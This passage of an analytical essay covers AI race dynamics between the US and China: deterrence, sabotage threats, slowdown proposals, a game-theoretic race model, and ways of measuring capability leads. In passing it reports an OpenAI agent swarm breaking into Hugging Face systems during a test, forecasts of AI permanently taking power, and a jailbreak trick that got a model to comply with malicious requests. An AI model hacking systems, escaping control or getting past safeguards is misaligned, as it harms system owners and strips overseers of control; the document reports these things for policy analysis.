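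The size of the lead needed to break deterrence therefore depends on the pace of military research. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. A century of progress would then arrive by 2040, while the United States was still bringing its next class of missile submarines into service. A six-month lead would be worth five years of research at the earlier pace. That might be enough to find a careless rival's submarines, but probably not to find every weapon of a rival that kept changing how it hid them. To break deterrence, the leader would have to develop and install the new equipment before its rival could adapt, and then rely on it without a full test.

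Deterrence also works only between countries. It would not stop an AI-enabled coup, whose leaders would inherit their country's nuclear weapons.

### The threat of sabotage

A rival can act before the leader is strong enough to threaten it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that countries can deter one another from trying to dominate through AI. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

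They start with a country watching a rival build superintelligence. If the rival loses control of it, everyone is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it may gain what they call a strategic monopoly, in which even nuclear weapons no longer protect others from its demands. The watching country has reason to stop the project either way. It could begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then physically damage data centres if those failed. Because data centres are hard to protect, the three think a country considering a bid for dominance already has to expect sabotage.

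For the threat to keep the peace, each side has to know what the other will tolerate. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities and let others see enough of what happens inside them. A rival that fears falling behind may be tempted to strike early, but it won't necessarily do so. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

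The obvious weakness of this view is that rivals may not notice a lead in time to limit it. Although a large data centre is hard to hide, a developer can easily hide a better training method used inside it. At the present pace, a developer that keeps a model internal for a few months conceals only a few months of progress. If AI research sped up as much as Davidson thinks possible, the same period of secrecy could conceal most of the progress that mattered.

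A rival that acts early may attack a harmless project and start a war. Waiting for clear evidence could be just as bad, because under accelerating growth the gap widens mostly at the end, and the rival may have no time left to act. Pimpale thinks sabotage works only early, because a leader far enough ahead will already have trained the AI its rivals were trying to prevent.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar arrangement and expresses considerable uncertainty about whether it is likely or would be stable. Countries could make it more dependable by closely monitoring each other's AI projects and keeping the means to stop dangerous ones, which would be much closer to a shared off switch than to a standoff. Without such monitoring, the threat of sabotage fails whenever a project can go from looking ordinary to being decisive before its rivals notice, agree on a response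 and carry it out. Monitoring might give rivals enough time to act even if progress is quite fast.

### Adoption

Even if nobody attacks a leader, it still has to use its models to gain influence. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain power less by inventing a major technology than by spreading it through their economies. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, an industry built on recent science, but the United States became the stronger economy. Ding argues that this was because the United States spread machine tools and standardised parts across many industries and trained large numbers of ordinary engineers to use them. He also attributes Britain's earlier rise partly to its wide supply of skilled mechanics, not just its famous inventors.

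Differences in adoption time can easily be larger than today's leads in models. Suppose one country gets a model seven months before its rival but takes five years to put it to use across its economy, while the rival takes three. The rival finishes 17 months earlier. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting mainly on the best models and China as betting on cheap, good-enough models that it can use everywhere. If Ding is right, a country could have the best models and still fall behind in putting them to use.

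Armies also have difficulty adopting AI. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security officials, who often named adoption as the deciding factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared an army that has AI but can't absorb it to someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". Pruet and colleagues also estimate that the AI chips in the United States could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. As of February 2026, nobody had found a way to use that much output to change the basis of a country's power.

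In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is its ability to change the world around it. Writing mainly about whether people can keep control of AI, they argue that people can let capability grow while still limiting what systems are allowed to access. The distinction is just as useful for the company that owns the system. A model that can run a power station gives its developer no power over the electricity supply until somebody connects it, and whoever connects it can usually attach conditions.

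Those who expect a lead to give control answer that future AI might take very little effort to adopt. Past technologies spread slowly because people had to learn new skills and reorganise factories around them. An AI system that could do a whole job, including fitting itself into a company, would remove much of that delay. It would also weaken Ding's argument, which depends heavily on how many people a country can train to use a technology. Ding's cases unfolded over decades and all involved human engineers, so they can't settle what would happen without any.

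The leader might not need wide adoption either. A developer could use its best models only on its own research, where it has no customers to persuade, and a government could begin with a few military units. Such narrow use would be enough for some coups. It would be much less useful to a country that wanted to outproduce the rest of the world, because factories, mines and power stations would still take time to build.

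Adoption would no longer be much of a limit if AI could install and run itself in months instead of years, and if the people who control factories and armies allowed it to. The first condition depends on how capable the models are, but the second depends on people who may become more cautious about handing over control as the company or country supplying the AI gets further ahead.

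## Whether to widen a lead, spend it on caution or prevent it

People who agree on how much power a lead gives can still disagree about what to do with one. A government that is ahead could try to widen its lead, slow down and use the time to make AI safer, or help set up arrangements that stop anyone, including itself, from getting far ahead.

### Widening it

In May 2026 Anthropic called for the United States and its allies to build a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures. In one, the US government has tightened its export controls on chips and made it harder for Chinese companies to distil American models, so China doesn't match the US models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the government has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for this gap by deploying its models faster in its economy and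 army and by selling cheap AI services abroad.

Anthropic mainly fears dictatorship, since AI could replace the people authoritarian governments rely on to watch and punish everyone else. The company also thinks a large US lead would make AI safer. If Chinese developers were close behind, US companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to pass rules that might erase the lead. Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead.

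Its evidence is mostly about Chinese practice. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for US models. These figures suggest that a Chinese lead would be less safe, but they are weak evidence of whether US companies would behave better with a larger lead. Even with a two-year lead over China, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would be as close to each other in capability as before.

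The Trump administration also wants to stay ahead, but for different reasons. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent considers a US lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* recounts that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the US lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Sacks's reasoning rules out slowing down at any size of lead, whereas Anthropic wants a large lead partly so that companies have time to be careful.

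The usual objection to widening the lead is that China will see the attempt as a threat and race harder. Chinese officials do describe it as a threat. When Amodei repeated the call for chip controls in September, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to hold it back.

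It is harder to tell whether the pressure makes China race faster. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its biggest chip programmes years before the export controls. To develop its own industry, China has also avoided some Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Both facts suggest China would be trying to catch up anyway. But it can retaliate, for example by restricting exports of the rare earths that US missiles and drones need.

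Rules that hold back Chinese developers of open-weight models would also benefit Anthropic commercially because, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University notes, it competes with them. That interest doesn't make Anthropic's argument wrong, and people with no stake in its sales make parts of it too. But it is a reason to be careful with the parts that depend on the company's word, such as the claim that US developers would test their models more thoroughly if they had a larger lead over China.

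There is a similar debate about companies. Amodei admits there is a tension in Anthropic being at the front, but defends its position as a way to spread good practices. The blogger Zvi answers in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company can also spread them from second place.

### Spending it

A leader that slows down loses its lead gradually. If the United States is six months ahead and China keeps up its present speed, US developers could stop for six months, or work at half speed for a year, before China drew level. Either choice would delay each of their later advances by six months.

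China might slow down if the United States halted, because its developers learn so much from American ones. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the US lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up after a US halt. Chinese developers would have no newer American models to distil and fewer American methods to copy. These figures imply that they would progress at between a third and two thirds of their present speed.

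The year is a judgement and could be too long. After a halt, Chinese developers could go on copying the American models already on sale until they had nearly caught up, but they would lose help in going further. On the other hand, the AI Futures Project thinks that a slowdown might leave the United States further ahead later. US companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services, so if they raced to build far more capable ones, China might steal them. Slowing down would give the companies time to improve their security first.

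To show how much the time might be worth, the group supposes that AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from automating all programming to outperforming the best human experts at nearly everything. In its example, that pace carries a 75% chance that AI permanently takes power from humans. Strict limits on risk, set so that the United States stays ahead of China, cut that to about 40%. The numbers are illustrative, and the group says it is very uncertain about them. Still, even these supporters of spending the lead expect much of the danger to remain afterwards.

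The group would prefer to spend most of the time late, when models are more dangerous but also more useful for safety research. It is confident that companies should slow down sharply by the time they would rather fire all their human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. The members disagree about whether companies should slow down sharply before then. A government that waits may change its mind, or AI may pass that point while the government is still arguing about whether it has been reached.

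*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from September, made the best-known case for slowing down. Amodei had thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind after AI began to speed up its own development in the summer of 2026 and a swarm of OpenAI's agents, during a test that July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

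Amodei thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democracies agree on limits, and that their governments then seek agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

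Amodei also promised that pacing would not make the United States lose its lead, which is hard to reconcile with his estimate that the lead is seldom more than six to 12 months. If China kept up its speed, the lead would allow a delay of a year at most. He therefore also calls for tighter chip controls and a lead "as large as possible". Because he wants to widen the lead to allow a longer slowdown, his proposal faces objections both to widening a lead and to using it for caution. If China reacted to the controls by refusing to negotiate, the slowdown would have to end once the lead was gone.

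Others doubt that any realistic lead is long enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and use the pause to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, he would have US developers resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. The group thinks an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades, compared with a year or so if the United States acted alone.

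### The political response

Amodei's competitors Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, quickly joined him in supporting the idea of a slowdown. Trump called the concerns "a hoax" and refused a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Sacks suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would handicap newer companies, and told developers that if their unreleased models frightened them, they could slow down without anyone's permission.

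Sacks is right that developers could slow down, but a company that did so alone could slow down only as much as its own lead allowed. Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination between developers are legally difficult, so they may need the government's help to slow down together.

Congress was divided. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against rushed rules that might help China, while Representative Ro Khanna wanted a full pause on AI that improves itself. For the state-backed Global Times, Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, interviewed Chinese experts who considered the disagreement superficial because both sides wanted to contain China. They have a point about the shared aim, but the choice between the two positions could still matter to China, which would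 also suffer if an American system escaped control.

The two governments have still talked. In late September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent says that on the same trip Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included the agreement. The agreement also doesn't weaken either country's position in the race, whereas a joint slowdown might.

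### Preventing it

Some people would rather that nobody had a large lead. One way to prevent one is to keep several developers at about the same level, so that each can check the others. *AI centralization and the One Ring* argues that having several projects could remove much of the danger of a single dominant one. Customers could leave a developer that abused its position, and a rival with equally good models would be more likely to discover hidden loyalties in that developer's systems.

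However, a balance among developers is also a close race. If Anthropic is right that close races weaken safety work, the arrangement that best prevents a coup may make an accident more likely. The balance may also not last, because recursive self-improvement could turn a small difference between developers into a large one.

The opposite approach is to merge the competing projects. Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, consider a single project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Merging would end the race between Western companies, but its effect on the race with China is unclear. A larger US lead might persuade China that it couldn't win or make it try harder.

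*Should there be just one western AGI project* suggests that China might try to slow a merged project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. Even with a bigger lead, the project might also find it harder to pause at the crucial time if politicians had created it to beat China. The effect on security is also uncertain, because a single project would probably be harder to steal from but would be a more tempting target. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that merging would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate too much power.

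Sharing the project among countries might reduce that danger. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together with companies. He argues that people would see such a project as more legitimate than one owned by a technology giant or a single country, and less threatening to others. It would begin with a pilot, gradually take in the remaining projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries. Until that last stage, China would still face a Western lead, which would be more organised than before.

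A narrower monopoly might be enough. Forethought suggests that an international project should control only large training runs aimed at the most dangerous abilities, above all the ability to automate AI research. Private companies could still build AI for medicine, forecasting or negotiation. Countries outside the project would benefit from those systems and so have less reason to race. This line would be hard to draw, since a model that is good at ordinary programming already helps somewhat with AI research.

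All of these designs transfer the lead to whoever runs the project rather than removing it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario in which progress is so fast that the first project to build AGI decides what happens to the world, and any sharing of power afterwards is that project's choice. Having several governments on the project's board would make a takeover harder only if they had practical means of stopping it, such as hardware in different countries and inspectors whom the director could not dismiss. The fictional Dr. Reeves also worked under a government and took power anyway, because nobody outside the project could check its AI. The objection that a joint project concentrates power seems correct unless the project has such safeguards. They would probably slow the project down, but that matters less if no serious competitor is left outside it.

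### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition affects safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and a team can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ |
| μ | How much capability matters compared with risk-taking |
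| s | A team's precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) |
| e | Enmity between teams, from 0 to 1 |

The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. If e is 1, a team dislikes another team's success as much as a disaster. The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own precautions.

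Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. All the teams choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one of them reduces its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But the extra risk of disaster also costs it ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

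se/μ = 1/n

which gives s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses

s = c/(en − e + 1)

again up to 1. Weak teams gamble and strong ones are careful.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, what matters is the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ. When the leader chooses precautions s, the runner-up can overtake it only by going below s − Δ. Winning like that is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), and the most careful the leader can afford to be is

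s = Δ/e

up to 1. With e at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes precautions of 0.3, leaving a 70% chance of disaster. A leader that is 0.8 ahead leaves a 20% chance.

The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to give the overall chance of disaster in five cases.

| Teams | Enmity e | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
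| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

It is always safest for teams to know no one's capability, including their own. Whether it is safer for them to know only their own or everyone's depends on the case. When each team knows only its own, a reckless winner is possible only if all the teams are weak. When they know everyone's, it is possible if the top two are close, and if μ is large, that is much more common than all the teams being weak. But when both μ and enmity are low, as in the fourth case, knowing everyone's capability is safer.

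The model supports Anthropic's claim that close races weaken safety, since a leader with a larger Δ can be more careful. It supports the objection equally well, because the leader's precautions depend on Δ divided by e, and a policy that doubled both the lead and the enmity would leave those precautions unchanged. Merging teams usually improves safety too, because it lowers n. But the model leaves out what the winner does with its power, so it can't show whether a merged project is a good idea.

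The model also leaves out much of how AI companies compete. Its teams race once, their capabilities never change, they can't copy each other, and nobody outside the race can stop it. Real developers release AI systems every few months, and some of their safety work improves their products. The model's percentages are useful for comparing cases, but they aren't forecasts.

### Whether to publish measurements of leads

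Taken literally, the model implies that developers should not be told how they compare. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Such ignorance is no longer possible, because developers test their own models constantly and can try their rivals' as soon as they are released. The realistic choice is between the last two columns of the table, where publishing everyone's results raises the risk in three cases, makes almost no difference in one and lowers it in another.

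Publishing the measurement is most dangerous when the developers are hostile and it shows that they are close. A large measured lead would let the leader relax. In the model, it would also make the follower give up, but a real follower might spend more instead.

Secrecy has drawbacks that aren't in the model. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that it can prevent teams from trusting each other enough to make an agreement, and an agreement could make all of them safer than any equilibrium in the table. A slowdown agreement would be hard to enforce if nobody could tell who was ahead.

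A third party could hold the information about how close competitors are. The AI Futures Project wants auditors to see test results for unreleased models so that the government can adjust its limits, and Amodei's evaluators could do something similar. A regulator would then know that two companies were nearly level without either company learning it. This would be much harder between the United States and China, because each government is a competitor. But the case for spending the US lead on caution depends on the US speeding up again before China gets in front, which it can't do safely without a good estimate of how close China is.

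## Measuring a lead with capability tests

Published estimates put the best Chinese and open-weight models about three to ten months behind the best released US models. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers convert test scores into time.

### From test scores to one scale

A model that scores 60% on an easy benchmark may be weaker than one that scores 20% on a hard one, and many pairs of models have never been tested on the same benchmarks. To make models comparable, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Examiners use a similar method to compare students who sat different exams.

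They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope and e is about 2.718. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The curve is nearly flat close to 0% and 100%, so two models will get nearly the same score on a benchmark that is far too easy or far too hard for both. In between, the slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability.

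Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same ten-point lead in capability adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so it looks more than twice as large on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML.

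The formula can also run backwards, from a score p to a capability:

C = D + (1/α) ln(p/(1 − p))

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds, so a score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. When two models take the same benchmark, D cancels out, and the gap between them is the difference in the logarithms of their odds, divided by the slope.

Models that take more than one benchmark link the benchmarks, so models that never took the same one can be compared. Suppose three invented models, Elm, Fir and Hazel, take two benchmarks with slopes of 0.1. Elm and Fir score 50% and 80% on the easy one, and Fir and Hazel score 20% and 50% on the hard one. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so Fir is 1.39 ÷ 0.1, or about 14 points, above Elm. By the same calculation, Hazel is about 14 points above Fir, and therefore about 28 points above Elm.

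In practice nobody knows the slopes beforehand either. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate 255 unknowns: a capability for each model, plus a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. Their program adjusts these until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. It uses no release dates or compute figures, so the fairly steady rise in capability over time is a result of the calculation, not an assumption.

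A single number per model predicts most scores well, but the errors follow patterns. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The number also depends on which tests are included. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, and the collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A different but equally sensible collection could reverse the order of two close competitors.

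### Anchors and error bars

The test scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Researchers therefore have to choose two numbers. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the published index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, to 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, to 150.

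In the paper those two models score 1.81 and 2.65. A difference of 0.84 on the paper's scale is thus worth 20 points on the index, which gives an approximate conversion:

ECI = 130 + 20(C − 1.81)/0.84

The original GPT-4's score of 1.60 converts to 125, and o3's score of 2.51 converts to about 147. Epoch AI scored the two OpenAI models at 126 and 147 in September 2026, after adding many newer models and changing how it fits the curves, so the relative positions of older models seem fairly stable.

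A lead stated as a percentage of an ECI score is meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary. A model at 160 is 6.7% above one at 150. If Epoch AI had set its anchors at 30 and 50 instead, the same two models would be at 60 and 50, a difference of 20%. Stanford University's figure of 2.7% for the US lead over China is also hard to use, because it is a difference in scores, and nobody can convert it into months without knowing how quickly those scores rise.

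Each score also has a margin of error. Ho and colleagues estimated it by shifting one model's estimated capability until the overall fit became 5% worse. Epoch AI now calculates a range of plausible values for each model and publishes the average with a 90% interval. It requires at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, since results near the ends of the curve provide little information. The two anchors have no error bars because their values are fixed by definition, and every other interval is relative to them.

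The intervals are wide compared with the gaps between leading models. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Claude Opus 5, at 161.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 161.1, are both well inside that range, so the data don't show which of the three was best.

Scores can also change after publication. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that every model's score is recalculated when new results are added, so a score may shift slightly without a new test of that model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had a score of 166 when Lee compared it with Claude Fable 5.1 but 169 when Fable 5.2 overtook it in November, and recalculation could explain the difference. It is safest to compare scores from the same version of the index.

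### Turning points into months

Converting a score gap into months, as with Alder and Birch, requires the speed at which the best score has been rising. Epoch AI puts that at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra, the previous best. The gap is 5 points:

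5 ÷ 14 = 0.36 years, or about four months

The length of a lead in months depends on the period used to average the rate of progress. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which ended in December 2025, found that scores rose 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and about 15.5 points a year after it (90% interval 13 to 18). Fable 5.2's lead is still worth about four months at the later rate, but it would be worth seven at the earlier one. A score gap from 2023 therefore represents much more time than the same gap today.

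The margin of error matters more. Suppose both scores have the same margin as Claude Fable 5's did in September, about three points either way, and the errors are independent. The margin for the difference is then √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so a measured lead of 5 points could be anything from 0.8 to 9.2 points, or three weeks to eight months. The true range is probably somewhat narrower, because both models took many of the same tests and some of the errors cancel out.

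The four-month figure is how long the whole field has usually taken to improve by five points. Even if it were precise, it wouldn't measure how long a competitor needs to catch up. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2 after eight days, because OpenAI had already been working on Astra.

Fable 5.2 also scored unusually high for its release date. Epoch AI's trend, fitted to models released up to June, predicted a score of about 168 for a new leader in mid-November, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is at the top edge of that range. One high score could be luck, but if progress has become faster, each point now takes less time to gain, and the conversion above makes the lead look longer than it is.

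An index like this could give some warning that a leader was pulling away. Ho and colleagues tested theirs on simulated data in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled, and it usually detected the change within two or three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of cases where the pace had not changed. A delay of two or three months is short by present standards, but it would be long if recursive self-improvement widened the gap mostly in its last few weeks. The index also includes only models with enough public scores.

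### How eight points became four months

In its analysis of January to May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 8 points and four months on average. At a rate of 14 points a year, 8 points equal nearly seven months. Both averages come from the same test scores, but Epoch AI calculated the lag in months from release dates and used a generous standard for catching up.

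It calculated the score gap by subtracting the best open-weight score from the best overall score on each day. To find the lag, it took the best open-weight model on each day and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days since that date.

Epoch AI tested whether one model was significantly better than another by recalculating the index on many random samples of its test results, each repeating some results and leaving out others. It treated an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leading model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. An open-weight model can therefore pass this test even when the older model is probably better.

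Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, shows how much the rule matters. It scores 151.0 in Epoch AI's September scores. The best model on its release date was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.6. The first model to reach 151.0 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.1, on 18 November 2025, and the next leader was GPT-5.2 Pro, at 155.1, on 11 December. It seems plausible to count Kimi K2.6 as level with Gemini 3 Pro but not with GPT-5.2 Pro, because its interval overlaps only with Gemini 3 Pro's.

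| Way of calculating the lag | Calculation | Kimi K2.6's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap at the average speed | 7.6 ÷ 14 a year | 6.5 months |
| Dates, using the central scores | 18 November to 20 April | 5 months |
| Dates, counting a statistical tie as catching up | 11 December to 20 April | 4.3 months |

The first two lags differ because the best score didn't rise at its average rate. It rose by more than eight points between mid-November and April, so Kimi K2.6's deficit of 7.6 points had built up in only five months. The lag in the last row is shorter because it starts from the appearance of GPT-5.2 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

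Epoch AI found that its average lag for all open-weight models would rise from four months to six if an open-weight model had to have the higher central score to count as caught up. The treatment of ties therefore explains two of the nearly three missing months. Six months seems the better estimate, and four months is closer to a lower limit, because counting ties as catching up can only shorten the measured lag.

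### Other ways to measure a lag

Some researchers calculate time lags on each test separately instead of using the combined scale. They choose a series of benchmark scores, such as 5%, 10% and 15%, and find the lag between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

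Researchers who did this for 17 benchmarks in 2026 got about 110 such lags. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions the developers shouldn't have seen. The method needs no assumption about curves or average speeds, but it works only if the right models were tested on each benchmark. If nobody tested the first open-weight model that could have reached a score, the measured lag is too long. The researchers had an AI model judge which crossings were believable and sometimes overruled it, so the result depends partly on judgement.

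The private results may also overstate the lag a little. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured copy can score lower than the original. That could explain part of the difference between public and private results, but probably not all of it, because developers have an obvious reason to train for the public tests.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, often 50%. This length of time, called the model's time horizon, is easier to picture than an index score. If horizons double every four months and a follower's horizon is a quarter as long as the leader's, the follower is two doublings, or eight months, behind.

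Ho and colleagues found that a model's time horizon is roughly proportional to e^(3.69C), where C is its ECI score on the paper's original scale. The horizon therefore doubles when C rises by ln(2) ÷ 3.69, or about 0.19. That equals about 4.5 points on the published index, which Epoch AI rounds to five. By that rule, the eight-point gap between open and closed models meant that the closed models could handle tasks about three times as long. The relationship dates from 2025 and may not hold for models with much longer horizons.

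The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, states capability on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. A 400-point advantage means ten times the odds of solving a task:

ratio of odds = 10^(gap/400)

A model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a task, but less than ten times the probability. If the weaker model has an even chance, or odds of 1 to 1, the stronger model has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance.

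CAISI's evaluation gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and gave 1,260 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.

CAISI uses nearly the same mathematical model as the ECI, but it estimates the difficulty of individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks and assumes that all tasks have the same slope. It also gives equal weight to five fields (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics), so adding more mathematics tests would not make mathematics count for more.

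The choice of tests mattered more than the formula. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as US models that were two months old. On CAISI's tests, it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and two of them weren't public. On one of these, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On three mathematics competitions with public questions, V4 Pro was never more than three percentage points behind. Both models scored so close to full marks that the tests could hardly have shown a larger gap.

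### The published estimates

Most published lags are measured between open-weight and closed models or between Chinese and US models. By 2026 these were nearly the same comparison, because most leading Chinese models had open weights and the best US models didn't.

| Source | Period or date | Pair compared | Method | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Open-weight and closed | ECI, statistical ties count as catching up | 3.5 months on average |
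| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and US | ECI, scores within one point count as equal | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| First crossings on 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Open-weight and closed | Time between first models to reach a score | 8 to 10 months on private tests, 4 to 6 on public ones |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US | Elo-type scale, five fields | About 8 months |
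| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed | ECI, statistical ties count as catching up | 4 months on average, 6 without ties |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US | Elo-type scale | About 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed | Cybersecurity tests only | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |

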